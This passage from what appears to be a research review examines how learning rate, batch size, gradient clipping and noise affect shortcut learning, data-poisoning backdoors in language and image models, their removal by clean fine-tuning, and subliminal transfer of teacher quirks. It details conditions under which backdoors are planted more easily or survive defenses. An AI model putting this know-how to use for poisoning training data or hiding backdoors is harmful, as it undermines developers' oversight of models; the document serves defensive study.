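Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is very high for such mistakes. If the network favors the wrong class by a large margin M, the loss is about M, compared with about e^(−M) if it favors the right class by the same margin. If 2.5% of the images are exceptions, they contribute about 10% of the total loss at a margin of 1, but 95% at a margin of 5. The exceptions then dominate the gradient, and the network can reduce its loss quickly only by relying less on the shortcut. At a low learning rate this effect stays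 weaker, so the network keeps the shortcut and memorizes the exceptions.

Test accuracy correlated strongly with the largest share of a batch's loss that the exceptions reached during training, which supports this account. But this is a correlation across runs, and a direct test would change the weight of the exceptions while keeping the learning rate fixed. Focal loss does roughly this. It nearly matched a high learning rate on Colored MNIST but fell 7 points short on MNIST-CIFAR, so extra weight on the exceptions may be only part of the explanation.

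Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, give another reason why long steps weaken a shortcut. In CIFAR-10, a bright blue sky usually indicates a plane, but birds also appear against the sky. The two groups push the weights in opposite directions along an axis they label "sky = plane". Early in training, the network settles on a balance between them. As the network becomes more sensitive to sky, the loss curves more steeply along this axis, until each step overshoots the balance and the network alternates between predicting too many planes and too few. At each point, the group with the higher loss has the larger gradient, which pushes the network to use the sky less.

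They tested this by feeding a plain sky-colored block through image networks during training and measuring how strongly the networks responded. Under ordinary full-batch gradient descent, the response grew at first and then slowly declined while the predictions oscillated. With a very small learning rate, it kept growing. These runs had no gradient noise, which again suggests that step size caused the difference. Rosenfeld and Risteski also expect that larger batches may not reduce the influence of such opposing groups.

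Both mechanisms need training examples in which the shortcut fails. Without them, the network makes no confident errors and no group of examples counteracts the shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves for a simple nonlinear task that the shortcut competes with the real signal and inevitably dominates when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible. A high learning rate is therefore a doubtful remedy for a shortcut that almost never fails in the training data.

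### When the weak signal is the unwanted one

The calculation by Lu and colleagues applies whether or not the weak signal is useful. Suppose the strong signal is the main task and the weak one is a teacher's hidden preference. At a low learning rate, the student would fit the main task and stop before learning much of the preference. At a high rate, oscillation on the main task would keep the average error above zero, which would keep pushing the student toward the preference. A high learning rate would therefore help against an unwanted background cue but do harm in subliminal learning, because in both cases the model would learn more of the weaker signal.

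Subliminal learning resembles the model in one respect, since Blank and colleagues found a small, consistent push toward the teacher's trait. The comparison is otherwise uncertain. In the model, both signals reduce a single error, whereas a language model makes a separate prediction for every token. The model also uses squared error, which penalizes overshooting as much as falling short. Cross-entropy does not penalize a network for becoming too confident in a correct answer, so the errors need not alternate in the same way.

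Confident errors could also give rare signals more influence on training. A poisoned document departs from the ordinary pattern of text, so a model that confidently predicts an ordinary continuation has a high loss on it. If a high learning rate makes the model more confident, poisoned documents gain weight in the gradient, as the exceptions do in Colored MNIST. The exceptions in Colored MNIST teach the network to use the shape of the digit, which is what the developer wants, whereas poisoned documents would teach it the backdoor. This is an inference from the mechanism, as none of these studies trained on poisoned data.

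### What researchers have tested in language models

Very little of this evidence comes from language models. Rosenfeld and Risteski observed the alternating losses in a small transformer trained to predict text. In one pair of opposing groups, a colon was followed by "the" in one group and by a new line in the other. They measured the decline in the network's response to a cue only in image networks, so it is unknown whether the oscillation makes a language model rely less on such cues.

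In their experiments on a small image network, SGD jumped back and forth across the steepest direction, while Adam took much smaller steps there and moved smoothly along one side. The oscillation that drives learning of the weak signal in the theory could therefore be weaker in language models, which developers usually train with AdamW. The benefit of a high learning rate against shortcuts does not seem to depend on SGD, since Barsbey and colleagues found it with Adam on Colored MNIST and with AdamW on CelebA.

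*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) tuned text classifiers on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and on CivilComments, which contains online comments labeled for toxicity. With one balancing method, the best learning rate was 0.0001 on MultiNLI, with batches of 4, and 0.001 on CivilComments, with batches of 16. Barsbey and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the learning rate is the setting most likely to affect reliance on shortcuts. But we can't tell from the best settings alone what effect a higher or lower rate would have had. On CelebA, one method reached 84.3% worst-group accuracy at a learning rate of 0.00001, while another reached 75.6% at 0.001, so the choice of method can easily outweigh any general advantage of high rates.

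The patch experiment used only images, and the theories of benign oscillation and hidden directions rest on proofs and small simulations. No one has yet checked in a language model whether oscillation on the main task increases the learning of a weak signal. Researchers have compared preference transfer at several learning rates in subliminal learning. This comparison tests the prediction more directly, although a higher rate also moves the weights farther.

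## Are poisoned examples learned more easily with small batches?

In the most direct experiment, small batches made a backdoor far easier to learn, but the large-batch models had also trained for far fewer steps. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, fine-tuned three language models for code (CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART) to summarize Java functions. Each poisoned example had a trigger in the function and a fixed false sentence in place of the real summary. They tested three types of trigger, batch sizes from 1 to 32, and poisoned shares from 0.01% to 10% of the 10,000 training examples. Each model trained for ten epochs.

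With 10 poisoned examples (0.1%), the average attack success rate across models and triggers fell from above 80% at a batch size of 1 to below 5% at 32. Smaller batches also gave higher success rates across the other settings. Batch size did not significantly affect how often the models produced the false sentence without the trigger, so the small-batch models had learned to respond to the trigger.

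### Fewer updates at larger batch sizes

Wang and colleagues suggest that a poisoned example has more influence when it is alone in its batch, because the clean examples in a larger batch dilute it. But as the earlier calculation for 10 poisoned examples in 10,000 showed, dilution alone doesn't favor the main task over the backdoor. A simpler explanation is that the large-batch models' weights changed less during training. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005, describe no adjustment to it for batch size, and list it among the factors they did not test.

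| | Batch size 1 | Batch size 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates in ten epochs | 100,000 | about 3,130 |
| Share of the run spent on the 200 warmup steps | 0.2% | 6.4% |
| Mean attack success rate, 10 poisoned examples | above 80% | below 5% |
| Summary quality (BLEU-4), CodeT5 and CodeT5+ | about 19 | above 17 |
| Summary quality (BLEU-4), PLBART | about 18 | 2.7 |

BLEU-4 measures how closely a summary matches one written by a person. The scores for batch size 1 come from models trained on clean data. At a batch size of 32, PLBART had barely learned to write summaries, so its failure to learn the backdoor is weak evidence about poisoning. CodeT5 and CodeT5+ lost only about two points, so it is less clear that they were undertrained.

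The simple model from earlier gives a rough estimate of how much the missing updates matter. When noise dominates under Adam, K poisoned examples move the weights in proportion to K/√B. Ten examples at a batch size of 32 then count for as much as 1.8 examples at a batch size of 1, or only 0.3 with SGD. In all but one combination of model and trigger, success at a batch size of 1 was still zero with about three poisoned examples and above 80% with nine. Smaller weight movement is therefore enough to explain the failure at a batch size of 32, without any special effect of noise.

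The order in which the models learned the two tasks also fits this explanation. With five poisoned examples and a batch size of 1, CodeT5 and PLBART had average success rates below 0.01% during the first three epochs and learned the backdoor only afterward. By the Adam formula, ten epochs at a batch size of 32 move the weights about as far as 1.8 epochs at a batch size of 1. A model at that stage could already write reasonable summaries without having learned the backdoor.

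However, more training sometimes weakened the backdoor. With five poisoned examples and one of the triggers, the attack's success rate on CodeT5+ dropped from over 90% after four epochs to about 25% after ten. Wang and colleagues think the model memorized the five examples and stopped relying on the trigger they shared. Comparing batch sizes at the end of training can therefore miss a backdoor that was stronger earlier.

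### Number of poisoned examples versus percentage

At a fixed batch size, the simple model predicts that the number of poisoned examples matters and their percentage does not. Suppose K of N examples are poisoned, each with strength s. One epoch has N/B steps and the average push is Ks/N, so SGD moves the weights toward the backdoor by

η × (N/B) × (Ks/N) = ηKs/B.

The dataset size cancels out, as it also does with Adam when noise dominates. This assumes that clean examples do not push the weights away from the backdoor, which is plausible if none of them contain the trigger.

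The main evidence for this comes from pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor at every model size but 100 did not. They trained 72 models on 20 tokens per weight, or half or double that amount for the two smallest sizes. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents.

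Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when they contained a trigger. Raising the amount of training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages after a trigger, the attack reached 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes from 1,000 to 100,000. In formulas fitted to the fine-tuning results, the required number grows very slowly, roughly as log log n, where n is the dataset size.

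Earlier image research had suggested this. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports that the attack's success rate stayed almost constant as the training set shrank from three million examples. By contrast, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) kept the poisoned share at 1% while changing the dataset size and found no consistent trend, though it tested attacks that do not use a trigger.

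The rule has limits. In the code experiments, one poisoned example in 10,000 had no effect, while 20 in 200,000, the same percentage, planted working backdoors in CodeT5 and CodeT5+. With the simplest trigger, the backdoor's success rate in both models stayed above 60% with up to 300,000 training examples, but fell to between 2% and 3% when Wang and colleagues used all 454,451, so enough clean data did weaken the backdoor. PLBART did not learn the backdoor from 20 poisoned examples at any dataset size from 100,000 to 300,000.

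The number needed also depends on the behavior and on later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, of which up to 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, and tested whether a trigger made them run an attacker's command. The same amount of poison had much more effect on larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the more effective of two triggers succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts for the model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion. With the other trigger, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%.

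Apart from creating backdoors, poisoning can reduce a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that perplexity on clean text rose approximately as a power of the poisoned fraction. They compared models with the same token budget, so the fraction and the number of poisoned tokens rose together, and the result does not show which matters.

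### Poison spread over more updates

If a backdoor needs a certain number of updates, the same poisoned examples should have more effect when spread over more batches. Souly and colleagues tested this by resuming the pretraining of Pythia 6.9B, an open language model, halfway through its original run. Each batch held 1,024 text sequences. They varied the share of poisoned sequences in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often these batches came (every step, every second step or every fifth step).

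At a given density, the model needed about the same number of poisoned sequences regardless of how often poisoned batches appeared. At higher densities, it needed more poisoned sequences in total but slightly fewer steps. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model must take a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data. These steps apparently do not have to be consecutive, because putting four clean batches between poisoned ones made little difference.

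Adam's update rule may explain this. A batch with 10% poison contains about 100 poisoned sequences, which is probably enough for their average gradient to stand out from the noise. Adam then moves the weights by about η per step regardless of the gradient's size, so having 500 poisoned sequences instead of 100 adds little. This is an inference from the simple model, and Souly and colleagues did not test it.

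The result resembles the advantage of small batches in the code experiments, since small batches also spread poison over more updates. But the batch size was 1,024 throughout, and the effect appeared only when each poisoned batch contained many poisoned sequences, which Souly and colleagues do not expect in realistic attacks. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through billions of tokens, most are probably already the only one in their batch.

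### Learning rate and the position of the poison

Higher learning rates made backdoors easier to learn in both fine-tuning experiments that varied them. With 10,000 training examples, Llama needed fewer poisoned examples at higher rates, although the attack could succeed across a range of rates. For GPT-3.5-turbo, Souly and colleagues fixed the batch size at 1, used 1,000 training examples, and found that raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

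The simple model predicts a 16-fold reduction, to about six examples, if the backdoor requires a fixed amount of movement. The actual reduction was 4.5-fold. The experiment varied the number of poisoned examples in steps of 10, so the estimates are coarse, and the details of OpenAI's fine-tuning service are not public. Still, the number of poisoned examples needed clearly fell, and undertraining from larger batches cannot explain this because the batch size did not change.

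The learning rate when the model trains on the poisoned examples also matters. Souly and colleagues tried placing all of Llama's poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning. At a constant learning rate, the attack worked well with 100 or more poisoned examples. It was much less effective when the learning rate fell steadily toward zero, because the rate was very low by the time the model reached those examples. When the poisoned examples were mixed evenly through the data, the falling rate made little difference.

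Even at a constant learning rate, 20 poisoned examples planted the backdoor when they came at the start of fine-tuning but not when they came at the end. When the model had less clean fine-tuning first, fewer poisoned examples were needed at the end. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but suggest that the clean training moved the weights to a place where the backdoor was harder to learn. However, a backdoor planted at the start mostly faded during the clean training that followed.

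In the Pythia experiments, neither the learning rate nor the stage of pretraining had much effect on how quickly the model learned the backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained three checkpoints, from a quarter of the way through pretraining to almost the end, on batches that contained only poisoned sequences. When all three used the same low learning rate, each learned the backdoor within four batches. At their original learning rates they needed about as many, though the results were noisier at the earliest checkpoint, where the rate was highest. Four batches contain 4,096 poisoned sequences, which may be enough to hide any effect of the learning rate.

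Together, the two studies support the idea that a backdoor depends on how far training moves the weights in response to the poison. More poisoned examples, a higher learning rate, and a smaller batch at the same learning rate all increase that movement. Neither study isolates the effect of gradient noise. Wang and colleagues changed the noise and the number of updates at once. Souly and colleagues increased both the movement and the noise in each step when they raised the learning rate.

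### Image classifiers

Research on image classifiers includes many more backdoor experiments but does little to fill this gap. Wang and colleagues cite an image study, *Bag of Tricks for Backdoor Learning*, as evidence that batch size affects backdoors, but most comparisons treat batch size as a technical detail. *SoK* (2023), a systematic evaluation of image backdoors, used batches of 128 for two datasets and 32 for a third so that training would fit in memory. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 11,492 pairings of attacks and defenses across five poisoning rates, four networks and four datasets, but did not analyze the effect of batch size.

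In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) varied the number of epochs and the size of their neural networks, and the strength of regularization in simpler classifiers, but they used a batch size of 256 for all the networks. With enough regularization, some classifiers remained accurate on clean images without learning the backdoor. This result doesn't show whether a larger batch would have the same effect.

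### A case where small batches prevented the backdoor

A newer fine-tuning experiment found the opposite effect of batch size. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, combined a backdoor with subliminal learning. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for prompts that contained the name Michael. These lists were the poisoned examples, though none contained a German word. The clean examples were lists that the ordinary model wrote for prompts with other names or no name. The backdoor worked if a student model fine-tuned on both kinds of lists answered everyday questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael.

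Clean data strengthened this backdoor. A student trained on 5,000 poisoned examples never answered in German, even after as many steps as the longest mixed run. With 100,000 clean examples added, it answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael. Clarke and colleagues explain this by contrast. If every training prompt contains the name, the student has no reason to connect the German trait with the name instead of with the number task. Their regression model predicts that the student shows a fraction

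L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

of the teacher's trait, where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The constants a and c represent the pull toward the original model, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples give 3% alone and 76% with 100,000 clean examples. With only 500 poisoned examples, the figure is 25% however much more clean data there is.

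The formula contains no batch size, but batch size turned out to matter when poisoned examples were scarce. Clarke and colleagues trained students on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples for ten epochs, three times at each batch size:

| Batch size | Approximate updates | Poisoned examples per batch, on average | Highest rate of German answers in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 62,800 | 0.08 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
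| 32 | 31,400 | 0.16 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 64 | 15,700 | 0.32 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 128 | 7,900 | 0.64 | 30%, 0%, 0% |
| 256 | 3,900 | 1.27 | 24%, 2%, 24% |

The learning rate was apparently 0.0008 throughout, since Clarke and colleagues kept one configuration per experiment unless they noted a change. At that rate, the small-batch runs should have moved the weights farther because they made more updates, so undertraining cannot explain why they failed. The results at a batch size of 128 are unreliable, because other runs with the same settings reached between 0% and 6% in one set and averaged 21% in another. Nine runs at the three smallest sizes failed, while three runs at the largest gave some German answers. This contrast is more convincing, but it still rests on a few runs of one model.

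Clarke and colleagues point out that the backdoor first appears near the batch size that gives an average of one poisoned example per batch. Changing the amount of clean data at a batch size of 128 gave a similar pattern. With 50,000 clean examples, each batch again contained 1.27 poisoned examples on average, and both runs reached 16%. With 200,000, the average was 0.32 and the runs reached 0% and 2%. But the model can also learn the backdoor when the average is below one. With 1,500 poisoned examples among 400,000 clean ones, the average was 0.48 and the highest rates were between 42% and 62%.

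The experiments may disagree because they used two different kinds of poison. In the code experiments, each poisoned example contained the exact sentence that the attacker wanted, so the model could learn it from a few strong updates. Clarke's number lists provide a rare and weak signal. In the simple model with a curved loss, the weights would fluctuate four times as much at a batch size of 16 as at 256, given the same learning rate. These fluctuations could obscure a weak signal while leaving a strong one intact, but Clarke and colleagues did not measure them.

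The learning rate, chosen for batches of 128, may also have been too high for batches of 16. Repeating both experiments with a learning rate tuned for each batch size would help separate these explanations. The square-root rule gives a starting point of about 0.00028 in both cases. This would mean raising the rate nearly sixfold for the code models at a batch size of 32 and cutting it by almost two thirds for Clarke's students at 16.

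## Can added noise or a high learning rate block or remove a backdoor?

Added noise and a high learning rate can each help against some attacks. Added noise can stop an attack that uses a single poisoned example, but models trained with enough noise to stop larger attacks have lost most of their accuracy. A high learning rate makes a backdoor easier to learn while poisoned examples are in the training data, as the fine-tuning experiments on Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo showed, but training on clean data at a high rate can make a model forget a backdoor it already has.

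### Clipping each example and adding noise

The best-known method of adding noise is differentially private SGD (DP-SGD), which researchers developed to stop models from revealing their training data. It changes the training step in two ways. It first clips the gradient gᵢ of each example, shortening it to a length S if it is longer. It then adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients:

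clipped gᵢ = gᵢ × min(1, S/|gᵢ|)

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/B) × (the sum of the clipped gradients + noise)

The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation zS in every direction, where z is the noise multiplier.

No example can then move the weights by more than ηS/B in one step. Ordinary clipping shortens the gradient of the whole batch, so it sets the same limit only at a batch size of 1. In the earlier case of 10 poisoned examples in 10,000, suppose per-example clipping cuts the gradient strength of each poisoned example from 10 to 1. At B = 1, they move the weights by 10η in total instead of 100η. An attacker can make up for this by planting 100 examples instead of 10.

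The added noise obscures the movement that remains. Suppose a poisoned example always has a gradient of length S in the same direction. Over T steps on N examples, it appears about TB/N times and moves the weights by ηS/B each time, while the noise adds a spread of ηzS√T/B. For one example, this gives

movement / spread = B√T / (zN),

and K examples that push in the same direction have K times this ratio. For a fixed number of epochs, the ratio grows as √B, so a larger batch weakens the protection unless the developer also raises z. With ordinary gradient noise, batch size cancels out of the ratio.

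*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) reports that the same expression, apart from constant factors, approximates the privacy loss ε. Differential privacy guarantees that changing one training example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance. Leaving the allowance aside, changing K examples multiplies it by at most e^(Kε). Suppose training on clean data would produce the attacker's behavior by chance in one run in a million. At ε = 1, one poisoned example can raise that probability to at most 2.7 in a million, and ten can raise it to at most 2.2%. With fourteen, the bound exceeds 100%, so the guarantee gives no protection. At ε = 8, this happens with only two poisoned examples.

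### Separating clipping from noise

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, tested DP-SGD as a defense. Gradient shaping is their term for any method that makes poisoned gradients more like clean ones in length and direction. Their main attack added poisoned examples that looked normal and had correct labels, to make a retrained model misclassify one chosen test example without a trigger. The last column of the table gives the share of its original accuracy that the model lost.

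| Model and data | Poisoned examples | Defense | Attack success | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, purchase records | One | None | 46.58% | – |
| Logistic regression, purchase records | One | Clipping, S = 0.1 | 9.33% | Under 10% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | One | None | 50.00% | – |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | One | Clipping, S = 0.1 | 21.00% | 48% |
| Logistic regression, purchase records | Several | None | 100% | – |
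| Logistic regression, purchase records | Several | Clipping, S = 0.1 | Above 94% | About 1% |
| Logistic regression, purchase records | Several | Clipping, S = 4, and noise, z = 0.4 | 7.14% | 75% |

Clipping worked against a single poisoned example because its gradient was unusually long. In one case Hong and colleagues examined, the poisoned gradient averaged 7.46 times the length of the clean gradients with SGD and 1.14 times with DP-SGD. When the attacker could use several examples, tighter clipping only raised the number needed from about one to about five. Adding noise raised that number to 27.5, but the model lost three quarters of its accuracy. The noise stays the same strength throughout training while the clean gradients shrink as the model learns, so the noise eventually becomes larger than they are.

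The defense also gave some protection when only one stage of training used it. With light noise (z = 0.01) and a single poisoned example, the attack succeeded 17.81% of the time when only the retraining was private and 16.67% when only the original training was.

The study by Hong and colleagues offers only indirect evidence about backdoors. They retrained a small network on images of clothing, 1% of which had a white square in the corner and a false label. The altered images at first had much larger gradients than the clean ones, but the difference shrank as the network learned the trigger. Gradient clipping would therefore probably slow the learning of a backdoor mainly in the early epochs.

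### The cost to rare examples

A method that limits the influence of rare poisoned examples also limits the influence of rare useful ones. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a network on handwritten digits after cutting the number of eights to 500, compared with about 6,000 for each other digit. Ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on eights and 99% on twos. Clipping gradients alone or adding noise alone lowered accuracy on eights to 93%. Doing both lowered it to 77%, while accuracy on twos was still 98%.

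A typical batch of 256 images contained only two or three eights. In training with clipping and noise, their average gradient stayed above 100 in length throughout, but clipping cut each eight's gradient to a length of 1, which is similar to the size of the noise. When the dataset contained only 50 eights, about 0.1% of the data, the network could not learn them at any ε below 10. The ten poisoned examples in the code-summarization experiments made up the same share of their dataset. Larger batches narrowed the gap between the digits but increased the privacy loss, as the formula predicts.

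Later work reduced the drop in accuracy by starting from pretrained models. Berrada and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers with DP-SGD, using much larger batches than usual. At ε = 8, their best model reached 88.5% on ImageNet, 1.4 points below the same model fine-tuned without privacy. A chest X-ray model scored 89.24%, against 89.97% without privacy, on a measure of how well it ranks images with a condition above those without. Differences in accuracy between age, sex and race groups were not systematically larger than in ordinary models.

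These results weaken the objection that private training must be inaccurate or unfair, but Berrada and colleagues did not train on poisoned data. A guarantee at ε = 8 is too weak to rule out an attack with two or more poisoned examples. Actual protection may be better than the guarantee, since Hong and colleagues stopped many single-example attacks with settings that gave almost no formal privacy. But private fine-tuning does not protect against poison in the pretraining data.

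The extra computation is another obstacle, because DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for every example. For a larger image network, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov needed 3.5 hours for one epoch with DP-SGD and 8 hours for 30 epochs of ordinary training.

### Washing out a backdoor with a high learning rate

Many developers start from a model that someone else trained and published. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, studied an attacker who publishes a version of BERT, an early language model, with a backdoor in its weights. The victim then fine-tunes it on clean data. To first order, one step of this fine-tuning changes the loss on poisoned examples by

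−η × (gradient of the poisoned loss) · (gradient of the clean loss).

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and the poisoned loss rises by an amount proportional to the learning rate.

They compared three ways of planting the backdoor. BadNet trains the model on poisoned examples. RIPPLe adds a penalty when the two gradients conflict, so that fine-tuning damages the backdoor less. RIPPLES also replaces each trigger word's embedding (the vector that represents the word in the model) with the average embedding of words typical of the attacker's chosen label. Because the triggers are rare strings such as "cf", clean fine-tuning hardly changes their embeddings.

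*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) added a method that trains every layer to respond to the trigger. Fine-tuning mostly changes the later layers, so a backdoor in the early ones should survive better. The table shows how often the trigger made a fine-tuned model give a movie review the attacker's label. The first two columns come from Kurita and colleagues. The third comes from Li and colleagues, who used their own implementations and a different target label.

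| Poisoning method | η = 0.00002, B = 32 | η = 0.00005, B = 8 | η = 0.0001, B = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| BadNet | 100% | 39.5% | 12.0% |
| RIPPLe | 100% | 50.5% | 18.0% |
| RIPPLES | 100% | 63.1% | – |
| Layerwise | – | – | 56.5% |

Li and colleagues found that the backdoors began to fade at a learning rate of 0.00005, and that BadNet and RIPPLe fell below 50% by 0.00007. The layerwise backdoor lasted until the rate was too high for the model to learn the task properly.

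Kurita and colleagues also changed the two settings one at a time for RIPPLES. Raising the learning rate to 0.00005 cut the success rate from 100% to 65.0%, while reducing the batch size to 8 left it at 99.7%. Stronger gradient noise is an unlikely explanation, because the smaller batch increased η/B fourfold and the higher learning rate increased it only 2.5-fold. The distance the weights moved is harder to rule out. The Adam formula for noisy gradients implies that the higher rate moves them 2.5 times as far and the smaller batch twice as far, so the backdoor might fail somewhere between those distances. The comparison covers only one attack on one dataset.

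Planting the backdoor at a higher learning rate did not make it last longer. The backdoor therefore seems to have failed because of the high rate during fine-tuning, not because the attacker had planted it at a lower rate.

The learning rate needed to remove a backdoor depends on the task and the attack. When the attacker had the victim's dataset, a RIPPLES backdoor in a toxic-comment classifier still worked 100% of the time at a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 8. Li and colleagues found that on one spam dataset, even BadNet and RIPPLe backdoors still worked more than 80% of the time at that learning rate.

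High learning rates also hurt performance on the task itself. When Kurita and colleagues used the higher rate and smaller batch, an unpoisoned model's accuracy on movie reviews fell from 92.9% to 90.9%. In their spam experiments, training broke down at rates above 0.00002, though Li and colleagues trained on the same data at 0.00005 and classified nearly all the clean emails correctly. High rates could damage more in a chat model than in a classifier, including its safety training.

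### Fine-tuning with too little movement

In image classifiers, ordinary fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor because the network already fits the clean data. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored networks on a clean set equal in size to 5% of the training data. Attack success rates after fine-tuning first rose with the share of poisoned training data, then fell sharply when that share became large. For one attack they examined closely, the network trained with 5% poisoned data classified 99% of the clean set correctly before fine-tuning, compared with 92% for the network trained with 10%. The 5% network had little left to learn from the clean data, so its weights probably changed too little to disturb the backdoor.

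A high learning rate compensates for small gradients by making each step longer. Alternating high and low rates could limit the drop in accuracy, since the network can recover during the low-rate phases. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which takes its gradient from a nearby point with higher loss, can also keep the weights moving. Wu and colleagues include fine-tuning with SAM as a defense in their benchmark. The fine-tuning data must be clean, because SAM can strengthen a backdoor when poisoned examples are still present.

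However, searching for flat minima may not remove every backdoor. Wu and colleagues measured sharpness separately on clean and poisoned images. The loss on poisoned images was even flatter than on clean ones for several attacks that put the same trigger on every image, but very sharp for most attacks that adapt the trigger to each image. If SAM works by moving the weights away from sharp regions, it should be less effective against the same-trigger attacks.

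### When a low success rate is misleading

A defense can prevent the attacker's chosen answer without restoring the correct one. Suppose a trigger makes a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. If the defended network classifies it as a yield sign instead, the attack success rate is zero but the answer is still wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the network classifies correctly. Across their four datasets, defenses were worse at restoring correct answers when there were more classes.

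A backdoor may also respond to a stronger trigger after the original one has stopped working. Li and colleagues planted a layerwise backdoor using short movie reviews, then fine-tuned the model on long ones at a learning rate of 0.0001. With one trigger per review, the attack succeeded 15.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% for an unpoisoned model. With ten triggers, it succeeded 55.7% of the time. A test with a single trigger would therefore have made the backdoor look nearly harmless. However, ten triggers may also confuse an unpoisoned model, and Li and colleagues do not report that comparison.

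Measurements inside the model are consistent with this. After fine-tuning on short reviews, the early layers of the layerwise model still responded strongly to the trigger, and the response had weakened only in the last few layers. Further training might make the later layers use the early layers' response again, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

### Clean training in large language models

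Clean training weakened the English-to-German backdoor in Pythia 6.9B slowly and unevenly. Souly and colleagues poisoned the model with three different mixtures of poisoned and clean batches, then continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. All three backdoors started at nearly 100% but faded at different rates. One fell faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. They draw no general rule from only three cases, but a test immediately after poisoning does not predict how long a backdoor will last.

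In another run, they trained a late checkpoint on five fully poisoned batches, then finished the original pretraining schedule on clean data. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop took longer. The model also quickly stopped reacting to phrases that resembled the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to discover. The learning rate was near its lowest value this late in pretraining, which may partly explain why the backdoor lasted.

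Longer clean fine-tuning had a stronger effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After 100,000 clean examples, the success rate of a backdoor planted at the start of fine-tuning fell to almost zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples had created it. Training directly against the backdoor's behavior needed far less data. When Souly and colleagues trained poisoned copies of GPT-3.5-turbo to answer German questions in English, 100 examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 examples in 250 steps brought it close to zero. This method works best when the developer already knows or suspects what the backdoor does, because the examples have to teach the opposite behavior.

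Other backdoors have survived clean training, including those that Hu and colleagues planted in their terminal agents. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models.

Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate only while Pythia and Llama were learning the backdoors, so their experiments do not show whether a higher rate would have removed the backdoors sooner. They did find that training on 1,000 clean examples lowered Llama's score on a set of easy science questions from 95% to 50%, partly because the model stopped answering with the letter of the option it chose.

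## How do training settings affect whether a student model copies its teacher's quirks?

A student model can copy its teacher's preference strongly or not at all from the same training data, depending on the learning rate, the optimizer and how many of its weights are trained. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this copying, called subliminal learning, in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026.

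In their main experiment, Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the whole conversation) telling it to love owls, then had it generate lists of numbers. A student trained on those lists without the prompt came to name owls as its favorite animal. According to Nief and colleagues, this worked reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Cloud and colleagues found the effect only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

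A student copies its teacher's quirks much more strongly when both start from the same weights. Blank and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on lists from a copy of itself that favored cats, and the share of answers naming cats rose from 2.0% to an average of 67.7%. In students of four other sizes from the same model family, the same lists changed the share by between −3.7 and 0.7 percentage points. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between families. After training on a million lists from a Qwen teacher, a Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none out of 1,000 before training.

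### One small step from a shared start

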